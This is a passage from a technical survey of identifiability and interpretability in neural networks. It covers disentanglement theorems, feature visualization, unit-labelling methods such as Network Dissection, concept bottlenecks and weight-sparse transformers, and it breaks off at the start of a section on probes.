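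For example, suppose size and colour are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. We can convert each to the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back to percentiles. An object with size 0.9 and colour 0.5 then has the value 0.82 on both new variables. Across all objects, the new variables are also independent and uniform, but changing only an object's size changes both.

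Under the theorem, a method could still succeed if its design happens to favour the right answer for real images, so Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained six methods at six penalty strengths on seven sets of images with known factors, using 50 seeds for each combination, for a total of 12,600 models. They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. Depending on the seed, a run with a poor setting could therefore beat a run with a good one. Researchers could not reliably identify the most disentangled models by how well they fitted the images. Choosing settings on a data set with known factors and transferring them to another helped little. Settings chosen this way did at least as well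 as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% when the measure of disentanglement changed too.

The experiment also showed a difference between latent variables and activations. The randomly drawn latent variables z were close to uncorrelated, as intended. But in most of the methods, the encoder's means μ, which are activations, became more correlated as the penalty increased. Researchers usually take these means as the representation, so they are the numbers people would try to label.

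All six methods used the same network architecture with ten latent variables, so the experiment does not rule out that a different design would work better. But it shows that good scores from a few selected runs were weak evidence that a method worked. Selecting those runs required knowing the true factors.

### What side information adds

A second kind of observation can help determine the latent variables, but more data of the same kind cannot. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) adds an observed variable u, such as a class label or the time of a recording. The latent variables are independent given u. Their distributions change with u, but the function that turns them into data stays the same.

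A linear example shows why this helps. Two Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in the first half of a recording, so the axes cannot be identified from that half alone, just as in factor analysis. In the second half, the first source has variance 4 and the other still has variance 1. Rotating by 45 degrees then gives two variables with a covariance of 1.5, so they are not independent. Only the original axes give independent variables in both halves. Similarly, the height-and-weight construction works for any one value of u, but it would generally need a different function for each value, and the model allows only one.

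The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The data equal a one-to-one function of the latent variables, plus independent noise of an ordinary kind.
- For each u, the latent variables are independent.
- Each latent variable's distribution belongs to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian.
- The distributions vary enough. With n latent variables and k changing parameters for each, there must be at least nk + 1 values of u, and the parameters must change in nk independent ways.

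For five latent variables whose means and variances both change, 11 values of u could be enough. Under further smoothness conditions, the model is then identifiable up to reordering and a separate distortion of each variable. However, if the variables are Gaussian and only their means change, their covariances are the same for every u. One can then rotate the variables and their means together, so the model is identifiable only up to a linear map.

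Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five sources and 40 time segments. The recovered variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two disentanglement methods failed to recover them. Because the data were designed to meet the assumptions, the test confirms that training can find the solution, but not that real data have the required structure. The published paper also extended the theorem to discrete data, but Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. The theorem therefore does not cover text.

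Recovering the latent variables doesn't require training a generative model. In an earlier version of the idea, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner trained a network to distinguish real pairs of data x and auxiliary variable u from pairs with u shuffled (*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, 2018). They proved that solving this task can recover the latent variables. An ordinary classifier trained by backpropagation can therefore learn latent variables that are not part of its training objective.

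### Networks trained on labels

Class labels are a form of side information, and Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask what a network must learn in order to predict them. They assume that latent variables z produce the input x through a one-to-one function, and that the probabilities of the labels are

p(y|z) = softmax(Wz)

where W is a table of fixed weights, and softmax takes the exponential of each class's score and divides by the total. The network turns x into activations h in its last hidden layer, then applies its own weights U and another softmax. If training reaches the lowest possible error, the network's probabilities equal the true ones. The log odds between any two classes a and b must then match too:

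(u_a − u_b)·h = (w_a − w_b)·z

where u_a is the row of U for class a, and so on. The right side is linear in z, so every combination of activations that affects the choice between classes must be linear in z as well, even though both the data and the network may be highly nonlinear.

Suppose the log odds of class A against class C are 2z₁, and those of B against C are 2z₂. One network could have the activations z₁ and z₂. Another could have h₁ = z₁ + z₂ and h₂ = z₁ − z₂, and calculate the log odds as h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. The two networks make the same predictions on every input, so labels alone identify the latent variables only up to a linear map. If a third unit had no effect on the output, its activation could be anything.

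The theorem depends heavily on the assumption about log odds. For any classification task, one could define the latent variables as the log odds themselves, and the theorem would then imply only that a perfect classifier computes the right log odds. It applies to size or colour only if the log odds are linear in size or colour. If a label is most likely for medium-sized objects, the log odds might depend on size and its square, which would count as two latent variables under the theorem.

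The layer also needs enough units. Let n′ be the number of independent weighted sums of the latent variables that the labels depend on (formally, the rank of W after subtracting the average row). With fewer than n′ units, the best activations are not a linear function of the latent variables, except in special cases. The proof assumes that the latent variables vary continuously over a region that includes values a linear layer would map to zero. In simulations with n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders predicted the labels better than linear ones when the layer had two, four or six units, and both kinds were almost perfect with eight or ten.

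### From a linear map to single latent variables

Zhou and Klindt give two sets of extra assumptions that remove the remaining linear ambiguity. One set assumes that activations use energy. The label is generated first, and each latent variable then follows an exponential distribution, so its values are nonnegative and concentrated near zero. The activations are also nonnegative, and the number of units in the layer and n′ both equal the number of latent variables. Training is assumed to reach the solution with the smallest average squared activation among those with the lowest error and a fixed amount of variation within classes.

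Under these conditions, mixing latent variables in a unit raises its average squared activation. An exponential variable with mean 1 also has variance 1, so a unit that copies it has an average squared activation of 1 + 1² = 2. A unit that adds two such variables with weights of 0.71 also has variance 1, but its mean is 1.41, so its average squared activation is 3. Negative weights could cancel the means, but they would sometimes make the activation negative. The solution with the lowest average squared activation therefore has one latent variable per unit, up to order and scale. The theorem also requires the classes to be equally common and the latent variables to have the same entropy, a measure of spread, in every class.

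In simulations with five latent variables and no weight decay, only three of ten runs reached an average correlation of 0.90 between units and their matched latent variables within a million updates. With the strongest weight decay tested, all ten did, and in a later set of runs the average reached 0.994. Letting the units take negative values then lowered the average only slightly, to 0.968. But when Zhou and Klindt randomly flipped the signs of the latent variables one time in ten, the average fell to 0.770, and with signs flipped half the time it was 0.049. The absence of negative values in the latent variables mattered most in these tests.

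The other route allows more latent variables than units. Here the latent vector z comes first, and the label depends on it only through a smaller set of measurements, Mz, where M is a fixed matrix. At most k latent variables are nonzero at a time, and M must give different measurements for any two different vectors with at most k nonzero entries. If the layer also has at least n′ units, the part of the activations that the output uses distinguishes all these vectors.

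Suppose three latent variables contribute to two units in the proportions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and the units' activations are (1.6, 1.2). If only one latent variable can be active, it must be the second, with a value of 2. If two can be active, the first and third could have produced the same activations, with values of 1.6 and 1.2. A linear readout cannot recover three variables from two activations, but sparse coding can, because it selects the solution with the fewest active variables.

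This theorem covers recovering z when the proportions are already known. Learning the proportions from activations alone is harder, and sparse autoencoders for language models have to do this. In simulations with 16 latent variables and eight units, sparse coding with known proportions recovered the variables almost perfectly. When an algorithm had to learn the proportions too, the average correlation with the true variables was about 0.86 with one variable active at a time, and markedly lower with two or three.

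The table compares the main assumptions with real networks.

| Assumption | Which results need it | Do real networks meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A linear output followed by softmax | All four | Yes, for the last hidden layer of most classifiers and language models |
| The input determines the latent variables | All four | Only roughly, since one object can hide another |
| True log odds are linear in the latent variables | All four | Nobody can check this without knowing the latent variables |
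| Training reaches the lowest possible error on unlimited data | All four | No, though large models may come close on some tasks |
| At least n′ units | Linear recovery and both stronger results | Unknown, because n′ is unknown |
| Exactly one unit per latent variable | One latent variable per unit | Probably not, except by coincidence |
| Non-negative activations | One latent variable per unit | Yes for ReLU layers, no for a transformer's residual stream |
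| An energy cost on activations | One latent variable per unit | Weight decay is a rough substitute |
| Few latent variables active at once, and distinct measurements | Sparse recovery | Plausible for text and images, but hard to test |

### Networks trained on the next word

A language model is a classifier whose label is the next word, or word fragment. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, suppose that text arises from discrete latent variables such as tense, topic and sentiment, which may depend on one another. For the last layer's activations f(x), given the text so far, they derive

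f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁|x); log p(z₂|x); …] + b

The bracket lists the log posterior probability of every value of every latent variable, A is a fixed matrix, and b is a constant. On this account, a language model's last layer contains estimates like the one for the leaking pipe, but mixed together, so a single unit could combine the probability of the past tense with the probability of a sad topic.

The derivation has three conditions. The output weights must vary enough from word to word, which a large vocabulary makes easy. The probabilities of the latent variables must not change much from one next word to another. The text so far must also leave almost no uncertainty about the latent variables, which is the most restrictive condition. After "She walked along the bank", for example, a reader may still not know whether "bank" means a riverbank or a building. The formula is therefore least reliable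 when the posterior is spread over several possibilities, which is also when knowing the posterior would be most useful.

The matrix A is also unknown, so there are many ways to undo the mixture. Liu and colleagues look for a solution in which few concepts are present at once. They impose sparsity on the probabilities rather than on their logarithms. They point out that a concept that is certainly present has probability 1 and log probability 0, so a method that takes 0 to mean "absent" would wrongly count that concept as absent.

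### Agreement between runs is not truth

Researchers can train a language model twice and compare the activations from the two runs, but they cannot compare either set with the true latent variables, which nobody has observed. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) defines a separate property for each comparison. A representation is *statistically* identifiable if every perfectly trained run gives the same one, and *structurally* identifiable if every such run recovers the latent variables that produced the data. Both definitions allow a small error and a simple change such as a rotation.

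Runs that all come close to the truth must also be close to each other, but runs can agree without being close to the truth. Suppose a network's design always led it to start from height when it analysed heights and weights. Every run would yield height and relative weight, whatever process had really produced the measurements.

Earlier theorems showed that perfectly trained classifiers and language models must match in the last hidden layer, up to a linear map. Nelson and colleagues extend this to earlier layers. They assume that all perfectly trained runs give the same outputs, and that the part of the network after the chosen layer nearly preserves small distances, stretching or shrinking them by a factor of at most 1 + L. Under these assumptions, the layer's activations in two runs differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²).

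That bound grows quickly with distortion. The square root is already 0.14 for distortions of 1%, and it reaches 0.46 for distortions of 10%. The condition fails if later layers discard information that the chosen layer still holds, as they often do in classifiers. Nelson and colleagues say the condition is difficult to test directly, so they measured agreement between real models. The table shows the average mismatch between two runs as a fraction of the diameter of the activation space. Pythia-160M is a small language model, and ResNet-18 is an image classifier.

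| Way of aligning the two runs | Pythia-160M | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | 0.219 | 0.382 |
| Applying ICA | 0.202 | 0.312 |
| Best rotation | 0.150 | 0.206 |
| Best linear map | 0.131 | 0.175 |

Reordering units to match the runs unit by unit leaves the largest mismatch, so whole layers match better than single units do, much as in NETtalk. ICA finds its axes without comparing the runs, and it closes 25% of the gap between reordering and the best rotation for the language model and 40% for the image classifier.

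Some single units do have counterparts in other networks. Zhou and Klindt scored units in four image networks for how interpretable their responses were, then looked for the most similar unit in each of the other networks. Interpretable units had closer matches in all twelve comparisons. The pattern was weaker in three language models, and in recordings from two macaques it was not statistically significant. These results also show agreement, but networks trained on the same images could share a unit because it reflects a real factor or because similar designs and data lead to the same shortcut.

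To show that networks recover the true latent variables and don't just agree with each other, Nelson and colleagues also assume that the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, that the process turning them into data nearly preserves distances, and that the network reconstructs the data perfectly. For example, sliding a white square across a black background preserves distances because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. Enlarging the square distorts distances because a step changes more pixels when the square is large, but limits on the square's size and position keep the distortion bounded.

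If these assumptions hold, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA should recover the true factors. On four sets of images with known factors, this combination averaged 0.65 on a measure of how far each learned variable depends on a single factor, compared with 0.39 for the autoencoder alone and 0.59 for a β-VAE. But Nelson and colleagues used the known factors to choose the amount of weight decay, and the β-VAE's settings were also chosen this way. The scores therefore show what each method can achieve with good settings. They don't show how to find those settings without knowing the factors, which is the problem Locatello and colleagues raised.

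They also applied ICA to a large network trained on microscope images of cells, where nobody knows the true factors. They then tested how well a classifier could distinguish cells with a disabled gene from normal ones, using plates left out of its training. For the gene MTOR, the classifier ranked a random altered cell above a random normal one 70.5% of the time after ICA, compared with 69.0% after the activations had been made uncorrelated and 67.9% after a random rotation. The gains from ICA were small but appeared for all six genes tested. The classifier used decision trees, which split the data on one variable at a time and so work better when a useful distinction lies along a single axis. ICA's axes were more useful to the classifier than random ones, but they need not be the biological causes of the differences between cells.

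## Naming single units, 2009 to 2025

ICA looks for new axes in a layer, but most people who have tried to interpret a trained network have kept its existing axes and asked what each unit represents. Hinton could work this out from the weights in the family-tree network because they came directly from inputs representing named people. Deep inside a larger network, the weights into a unit come from other unlabelled units, so researchers usually look at which inputs make the unit most active.

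### Finding or building the inputs that excite a unit

In the simpler method, a researcher records the unit's activation for each input in a large collection of real inputs, then ranks the inputs by activation. The highest-ranked inputs are the unit's top-activating examples. If the first ten are all photographs of faces, the researcher labels the unit "face".

The other method builds an input, starting from random noise. It uses backpropagation to calculate how a slight change in each pixel would change the unit's activation, then changes every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed. This procedure is called gradient ascent, and the finished image is called a feature visualization. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), credit the method to Dumitru Erhan and colleagues in 2009. Later researchers, including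 Chris Olah and colleagues in 2017, added constraints that made the images more visually appealing.

The image needs some limit, because otherwise the procedure can keep making the pixels brighter. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, kept the sum of the squared pixel values at 1. Take a unit that reads two pixels with weights 3 and 4, and start from the image (1, 0), which gives an activation of 3. Adding a tenth of the slope gives (1.3, 0.4), and rescaling this so that the squares sum to 1 again gives (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04. Further steps approach (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 5. That image is a scaled copy of the weights, so for a unit in the first layer the method reveals nothing beyond the weights themselves. In deeper layers the slope changes from step to step, and the procedure can end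 at a local maximum instead of the highest possible activation.

Le and colleagues point out that top examples can reflect noise in the collection, while optimization can get stuck at a local optimum. Optimization can also combine things that never occur together. Suppose a unit adds up evidence for dogs and evidence for bathtubs. An image of the permitted norm that shows only a dog gives an activation of 1, and so does one that shows only a bathtub, but a blend of the same norm with 0.71 of each gives 1.41. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports such a case for one hidden unit of an image classifier, where optimization kept producing a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub wherever it started.

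Real photographs would have shown the dogs and the bathtubs separately.

### Units for faces, sentiment and Spider-Man

Le and colleagues trained a nine-layer autoencoder with a billion weights on unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They tested every unit as a face detector on 37,000 images, 13,026 of which showed faces. The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Always answering "no face" would score 64.8%, so the unit made roughly half as many errors. The best units for cat faces and human bodies scored 74.8% and 76.7%, where the baseline was also 64.8%.

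They picked the best unit and its threshold using the test images, which inflates the scores a little. But the alternatives had a similar advantage, and the best unit in the untrained network reached only 67.0% on faces, while the best of 100,000 image patches used as simple templates reached 74%. When Le and colleagues removed images with detectable faces from the training set and trained again, the best unit fell to 72.5%, so the face unit depended on training on faces. The label is still only approximate, since the unit misclassifies almost one image in five.

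A language model contained a unit with a closer fit. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, which reads text in order and carries a list of activations forward, to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a classifier to its 4,096 units, using reviews labelled as positive or negative, and found that the classifier relied mostly on one unit. With a single threshold, that unit alone classified 92.30% of a standard set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

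Radford and colleagues also ran a test that was missing from the work of the 1980s. They held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews, and the reviews came out positive or negative to match, although some of the negative ones contained positive sentences. This is much better evidence for a label than a list of examples, because it shows that the rest of the network uses the unit as the label implies. The training data probably helped, since a reviewer's opinion is useful for predicting almost everything else in a review.

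In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) examined CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Unit 244 in its second-to-last layer responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". Unit 483 in an older image classifier responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them. Goh and colleagues compare unit 244 with a human brain cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *multimodal neurons*, calls unit 244 the "Spider-Man" neuron, although it also responds to ordinary spiders.

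Researchers noticed all of these units because they were easy to name. These examples therefore don't show how many other units in the same networks can be named, or whether single units are easier to interpret than other directions in the layer.

### Units against random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the second point in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose random weighted combinations of the units in a layer and found the images that activated each combination most strongly. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for a combination shared a stroke or a loop. In AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, they shared a subject. The results looked as meaningful as those for single units, and Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units. However, they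 judged the images by eye and gave no score.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, supplied one. They assembled a collection of images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and other visual concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, their method works as follows:

1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and find the level that it exceeds only 0.5% of the time.
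2. Mark the regions of each image where the activation is above that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area where the marked regions and the concept's outlines overlap by the total area that either of them covers.
4. Give the unit the label of the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The threshold of 0.04 is low. If the marked regions and the outlines each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough, because together they cover 1,923 pixels and 77/1,923 is 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of labelled units but not the ranking of networks.

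They also asked people to check the labels. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, people could interpret 194 of the 256 units. For these units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. Some disagreements came from the choice of words, as when the method labelled a unit "crosswalk" and a person had written "horizontal lines". The method also cannot assign a concept that is not in its collection.

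Bau and colleagues compared units with other directions by applying a random rotation to the 256 activations and scoring the new axes in the same way. The number of distinct concepts with a matching axis fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The next layer could undo the rotation, so a classifier's accuracy can't be used to tell whether its axes match concepts.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The few images that activate a direction most strongly can resemble one another even if the direction doesn't follow any concept through the rest of the data. Network Dissection checks many more positions and penalizes a unit for missing the concept elsewhere. Its result is the better reason for studying units, at least in networks like this one. But it shows only that units match concepts better than random directions do, and some other carefully chosen direction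 might match them better still.

### Why the unit axes can be special

In most hidden layers, as in Sussmann's tanh networks, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so the computation depends on which quantities the individual units receive. The table shows two ReLU units, which replace negative totals with zero. The last column shows the result of rotating the two totals by 45 degrees before the ReLU, which replaces them with their sum and difference, each divided by √2.

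| Totals | After ReLU | Rotated, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 |
| −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The original units distinguish the second row from the third, but the rotated units don't, and no later layer could recover that distinction. Bau and colleagues could rotate their layer without losing information only because they did so after the nonlinearity.

This explains why the axes matter to the computation, but not why a property might line up with one of them. Suppose a network makes fewer errors when it ignores weak evidence. One unit adds up evidence for wheels and another for dogs, and each has a bias of −1. If the evidence is 0.8 for both, each total is −0.2 and both units stay at zero. A unit that mixes the two, with weights of about 0.71, gets a total of 1.13 − 1 = 0.13 and switches on, although neither a wheel nor a dog is likely to be there.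 A network can apply a separate threshold to each property only if each has its own unit. Training may therefore favour giving each property its own unit where separate thresholds reduce the error.

The argument doesn't require the property to be one that people have a word for, as the "mixed" unit in the encoder showed. A layer with fewer units than useful properties can't give each property its own unit, which is one reason some units respond to several unrelated things. The argument also doesn't apply where there is no unit-by-unit nonlinearity, as in a transformer's residual stream, because the layers that read the activations can absorb a rotation. Details of normalization and training can still favour single coordinates there.

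Even with ReLU units, the training method affects how many units can be named. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's inputs during training, raised the AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but clearly reduced the number of nameable units. Bau and colleagues suspect that it makes the axes easier to rotate during training. Retraining from different random weights gave similar numbers of nameable units. Tripling the layer's width gave more, but widening it further added few new concepts.

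### Whether nameable units matter

A unit might respond neatly to cats and still have little effect on the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 4 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.6. They then set each unit to zero and recorded how much the network's error grew.

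A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing it did. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a classifier of small photographs it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. Batch normalization reduced selectivity here too. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units might mislead researchers about how a network works, but they tested only selectivity for classes. A unit that detects wheels could score low on their measure because wheels appear in many classes, even though "wheel detector" would be an accurate name for it.

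Averaging accuracy over all classes also hides some of the effect of removing a unit. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit can badly damage accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy, and that selectivity predicts this narrower damage reasonably well. This is roughly what one would expect of a unit with a specific meaning. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises another difficulty, redundancy. If two units carry the same information, removing either one changes little, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

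Removing a unit from a finished network also can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units during training. So Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos added a term to the training objective that discouraged selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks did not need class-selective units, and that learning them made performance worse in some cases. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity does matter for learning during the first passes through the data. Selective units may therefore partly reflect how training went, and be a poor guide to what the finished network depends on.

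Some units still have both a clear meaning and a clear effect, and the sentiment unit is one. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite later experiments by Bau in which changing nameable units altered a network's behaviour. They recommend treating the choice of the single unit as a hypothesis to test, which seems right given such mixed results.

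### One unit, several datasets

A unit's top-activating examples depend on the collection of text searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied this dependence in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using Google's language model BERT. The model's final layer summarizes a sentence as 768 numbers, and they looked for the sentences that gave each number its highest values.

The label that seemed to fit unit 221 changed with the text used to test it, although the model stayed the same. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated the unit most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and described a historical event. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

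To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets drawn at random. In another 38% of the sets drawn at random, one of the two found a pattern. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but each unit had an average of 2.5 different ones across four collections of text. Units did no better than random directions, as one might expect in a layer where no ReLU or similar function acts on each number separately.

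Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so when one ranks highest in some direction, its neighbours tend to rank high too. Each collection occupies its own region, so the top sentences come from a different neighbourhood each time. A few unusual sentences also rank high in many directions. Among the Quora questions, the 1% furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of the top places, though removing them did not eliminate the illusion. The same explanation could account for Szegedy and colleagues' results with random directions, since image classifiers also place similar images close together.

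Some meanings did carry over between collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a unit's activation rose. It did for about 27% of unit-word pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four. The 1.9% is far above chance, so BERT does have some directions with a consistent meaning, though looking at the ten top-activating sentences is a bad way to find them.

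One remedy is to draw examples from varied sources. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does this for units that raise the probability of one particular next word, using top examples from at least two kinds of text. Researchers can also directly check such a unit's effect on the output, so its label doesn't depend only on the examples.

### What a built image leaves out

Feature visualization doesn't depend on a collection of examples, but the image it builds may be unlike anything the network normally receives. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the network processes built images the same way as natural ones. They used the output units of Inception-V1, an image classifier, because the meaning of an output unit is known. The "cat" unit, for example, is supposed to respond to cats. If the image built for "cat" shows what the network detects in photos of cats, it should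 produce activations in the earlier layers similar to those the photos produce.

Geirhos and colleagues scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the built images scored about 0, so a built "cat" was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that the built images show almost anything, while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

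A built image also doesn't determine most of a unit's behaviour, even if it finds the true maximum. The functions x and x²⁰ both rise steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, so they have the same highest and lowest points, but at x = 0.9 the first is 0.90 and the second is 0.12. Geirhos and colleagues prove more generally that, for neural networks without further restrictions, knowing the inputs that give the highest and lowest activations can't guarantee a better prediction for other inputs than guessing the midpoint. This is a worst-case result, and an ordinary unit may be more predictable. They advise using such images to suggest labels and confirming the labels in other ways.

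### Assigning meanings during training

Researchers can also train a network to have named units, instead of looking for names afterwards. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced one such design in 2020 under the name "concept bottleneck model". The network first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as "red breast" and "long beak" for birds, and then predicts the species from those concepts alone. Every training image needs labels for the concepts as well as the species. The concept units are no longer hidden in Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's sense of the word, because they have targets.

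But a training target determines only part of the information a unit carries. The unit can also pass on information about other features, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two equally common species both have a red breast and differ only in tail length, which is not on the list. The "red breast" unit could give a probability of 0.99 for the long-tailed species and 0.95 for the short-tailed one. Both values correctly indicate a red breast. In log odds they are 4.6 and 2.9, and a weight of 6 in the next layer makes that difference large enough to identify the species with near certainty.

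Training the two parts together rewards it. The usual penalty for giving the right answer a probability p is −ln p. With this penalty, an output of 0.95 instead of 0.99 for half the birds adds about 0.02 to the average penalty for the concept, but reduces the average penalty for the species from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to about 0.01. The unit would still pass any test of whether it detects red breasts, even though the network is using it to measure tails.

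Training the concept part first and then freezing it removes this incentive, but the probabilities may still happen to differ between the species. Rounding them to 0 or 1 stops the model from using these differences but lowers its accuracy. In the example, the rounded model has to guess between the two species and gets half of those birds wrong. If a tenth of all birds belonged to such pairs, accuracy would fall by five percentage points. A more complete list of concepts would reduce the loss, but someone has to think of the extra concepts and label them.

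Other methods leave the choice of concepts to training and only encourage units to be readable. One replaces the usual activation function with the Softmax Linear Unit, which multiplies each unit's total by its share in a softmax over the layer. In a layer of two units, totals of 4 and 1 become about 3.8 and 0.05, while totals of 2 and 2 become 1 and 1, so spreading a property over several units weakens it. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), this raises the share of units that respond to one concept without making the language model worse.

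### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried a much stricter constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a unit cannot easily share a concept with many others.

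To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

The part of the network that closes strings has 12 elements and nine connections. Early in the network, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. Removing these elements from the full network ruins its performance on the task.

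In another task, the model has to close nested lists. Gao and colleagues found that it tracks nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. A long list should dilute this average, so they predicted that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting an unexpected error supports a label far more strongly than fitting ten examples does.

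Gao and colleagues chose the three tasks they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work. Some units kept a single meaning across all the training text, but others did not, and in the harder tasks concepts still spread over several units. A weight-sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as a dense model of comparable ability, and the researchers don't expect such models ever to match the best ones. They have also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with linear maps to translate between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark unit in a sparse model and translating the change made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark, though a second experiment of this kind had a weaker effect.

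Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested whether single *weights* in such models have a describable role. They removed one nonzero weight at a time and had a language model describe where in the text this changed the predictions. The description passed if restoring the weight only in the places described recovered at least three-quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it only everywhere else recovered no more than a quarter. The table shows the share of weights whose descriptions passed. Drori's two models have the same design, but training forced weights to zero in only one of them. Pythia-70M is an ordinary small language model.

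| Model | On the text used to write the description | On one new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's pair gives the fairest comparison, because the other two models were trained on different kinds of text. The sparse model's advantage is less than twofold on the original text but more than sixfold over ten new samples. Most descriptions that seemed to work for the dense models fit the text that suggested them only by chance, much like the song titles in BERT.

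## Testing whether a layer carries a known variable, 2016 to 2026

People who name units start with a unit and look for words that fit it. Researchers can also choose a variable first and test whether a layer's activations contain it. Because they define the variable before looking at the network, a few striking examples can't suggest it. The variable may also lie along any direction in the layer.

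### Probes

The standard tool is a probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare to a thermometer because it takes a reading without affecting the network. A researcher labels a set of inputs with the chosen variable, runs them through a trained network, and records the activations h of one layer. The probe is a small classifier,

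p = softmax(Wh + b)

and training changes only W and b, while the network's own weights stay fixed. If the probe predicts the labels of new inputs well, the layer contains information about the variable in a form that weighted sums can extract.

Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to a 50-layer image classifier to predict the class of the image. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and fell almost steadily to 31% after the last. The class becomes easier to predict with a linear function, but no layer can contain more information about it than the pixels do, because each layer is a function of the one before it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a page of hexadecimal code for it. The code contains all the information in the photograph, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion from it.

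Even untrained layers can lower a probe's error. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers that still had their random starting weights reduced it from 8% to 2%.

### What a probe can learn by itself

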